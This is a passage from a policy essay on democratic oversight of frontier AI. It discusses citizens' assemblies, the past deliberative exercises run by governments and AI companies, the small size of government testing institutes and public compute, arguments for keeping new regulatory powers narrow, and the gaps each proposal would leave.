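*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) applied the idea to AI. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), by the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argues that an assembly could help developers and governments slow down together. It compares their situation to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each can leave to catch a hare alone. No hunter prefers the hare, and each settles for it only for fear that someone else will leave first. The hunters need assurance that the others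 will stay, so Landemore and Tang want evaluators to verify the pace of AI development and a witness that every side believes. Evaluators hired by a developer, using thresholds the developer wrote, cannot reassure its rivals. They propose an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and governments.

The comparison to a stag hunt holds only if everyone prefers a shared slowdown to winning. Zuckerberg has suggested that the industry does not need a shared slowdown, and a government that expects a decisive military advantage may prefer to keep racing.

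Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes a three-stage plan. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and never do, and produce a draft within months. Smaller groups would then debate the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies would send their conclusions to a global assembly, which could approve or replace the text. The final text would have moral rather than legal force, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

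Previous exercises differed greatly in what they changed.

| Exercise | Participants | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irish assembly on abortion, 2016–2017 | 99 citizens | A referendum in 2018, in which 66% voted to lift the constitutional ban |
| French climate convention, 2019–2020 | 150 citizens | 149 proposals, some of which became law, often in weaker form |
| Meta's forum on virtual reality, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Advice to Meta on bullying and harassment |
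| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | An experimental model |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme, 2023 | 10 funded teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants | Prototypes for consulting the public |
| Meta's forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time | Advice to Meta on chatbots |
| Anthropic's AI-led interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | Data on how people use AI and what they hope for |

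The number of participants seems to matter much less than what the organisers must do with the result. Ninety-nine Irish citizens helped change their constitution because parliament put the question to a binding vote. President Macron promised to pass on the French citizens' proposals "without filter", but the members later gave the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10. Landemore, who advised OpenAI's programme, says it never came close to what the company's reach could support. She also notes that a small internal team, with some outside experts, wrote Claude's new constitution in January 2026.

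Assemblies are badly suited to emergencies. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* accepts this and proposes a division of labour. Experts would diagnose an incident and officials would respond, within limits that an assembly had set beforehand. For example, an assembly could decide in advance how much evidence officials need before they cut off a model that hospitals use. It could later review whether officials had stayed within the limits. This answers the objection about speed and expertise fairly well, but someone else would still have to enforce the limits.

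Landemore acknowledges another weakness in her first stage. The companies would run the consultation, and their models would summarise the answers. She cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 models with a values survey in 88 countries and found that the models' answers were often more extreme than the average respondent's. Publishing the original answers, with names removed, would let independent researchers check the summaries.

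Other versions would give citizens stronger powers. According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have suggested adding an assembly to OpenAI's board or replacing the appointed members with one. One Project's *How to Make AI* calls for a global assembly and public ownership stakes in powerful AI companies. Both proposals would bring citizens closer to release decisions, but OpenAI's current owners would have to agree or be forced to by law.

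### Public compute and government experts

Governments could also hire more experts and buy more chips of their own. Their staff would test models before and after release, check companies' claims and advise legislators. Academics could use the public computers for research that companies have little reason to fund. Officials would then depend less on the companies they supervise. Anthropic's framework allows for government evaluators to eventually replace private ones.

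The two best-known institutes are small beside the companies they test.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Budget | About £66 million a year (2025) | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in the 2024 fiscal year |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | No official count; probably a few dozen |
| Budget as a share of Anthropic's revenue, at its late-March 2026 rate | About one day | About three hours |

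Both may have grown since, as governments have taken more interest in frontier models. The low American figure still matters because several proposals rely on federal testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's plan for national rules on similar grounds, saying that the plan covers preemption of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors the system would need.

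Public computers are small too. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. A training run that takes 20,000 such chips 87 days would occupy the whole machine for more than ten months. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of over 300 times as many chips as Isambard-AI has. In the United States, a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a national AI research resource. The project was meant to reduce dependence on industry, but its pilot began in 2024 with donations from companies including Nvidia and Microsoft.

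Public computers are unlikely to match those at the frontier, but testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. A few hundred well-paid specialists with a legal right to enter a company and examine its models could probably achieve more than another supercomputer. Britain has many of these specialists, but they don't have that legal right.

### The case for fewer new powers

Amodei makes some of the best arguments against regulation in the same essay where he calls for it. He writes that regulators often lack the information to decide well, and that rules written too early can create pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. He also complains that new drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through regulation. An AI agency could become similarly cautious, because officials get blamed for allowing a disaster but seldom for delaying a useful product.

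A delay would reduce company profits and make hospitals, scientists and people defending computer systems wait longer for better tools. A fixed deadline for each review would limit the delay, as would testing only for a few catastrophic risks. Some executives told Carvão and colleagues that heavy-handed rules would weaken American competitiveness. That worry is more convincing for a long approval process than for a test lasting a few weeks, although even a few weeks matter when competitors are so close.

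New rules could entrench large companies even if small ones are exempt. A start-up that grows past $500 million in AI revenue would need evaluators, reports and lawyers that its older rivals already have. Public funding for evaluations would reduce this disadvantage, but the first companies to be regulated would still have an advantage in shaping the tests.

Control of speech is the most serious concern, because a chatbot, unlike an aircraft, answers questions about presidents and wars. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of release, and points to Trump's order against "woke AI". A law could forbid conditions on political content and require officials to publish their demands, except for details that would help attackers. Courts could enforce this only if companies were willing to complain, and a company that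 needs export licences or defence contracts may prefer to stay quiet.

These are good reasons to keep new powers narrow, but the government would still have some control over developers without any new laws. Commerce withdrew Fable 5 under an old law, and Rozenshtein concluded that Congress would have to set proper standards if the federal government wanted to switch models on and off. A narrow statute could reduce the government's power. Anthropic's draft would bar every federal agency from suspending a model on its own, and only Commerce could ask a judge to order a suspension.

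Congress may prefer weaker reforms than these. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the toughest state bills on frontier AI failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. But Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators in September 2026 wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, though their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

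### What the proposals could not fix

| Proposal | What would remain |
| --- | --- |
| Power to block a model | People could keep using open weights they had already downloaded |
| Independent audits | A developer could accept the criticism and release the model anyway, unless a regulator had the power to stop it |
| Delegated rule-making | A new administration could weaken the rules or stop enforcing them |
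| Citizens' assemblies | Governments and companies could ignore the recommendations |
| Public compute and expertise | Developers could refuse access if no law required it |

Under all five reforms, Nvidia would still choose which customers get scarce chips first, and developers would still choose most of the skills they train their models to have. American laws would not bind a Chinese developer that sells only in China. A user in Toronto could comment on a draft American rule or be chosen by lot for a global assembly, but would still have no vote on the officials who can cut off access to the model.
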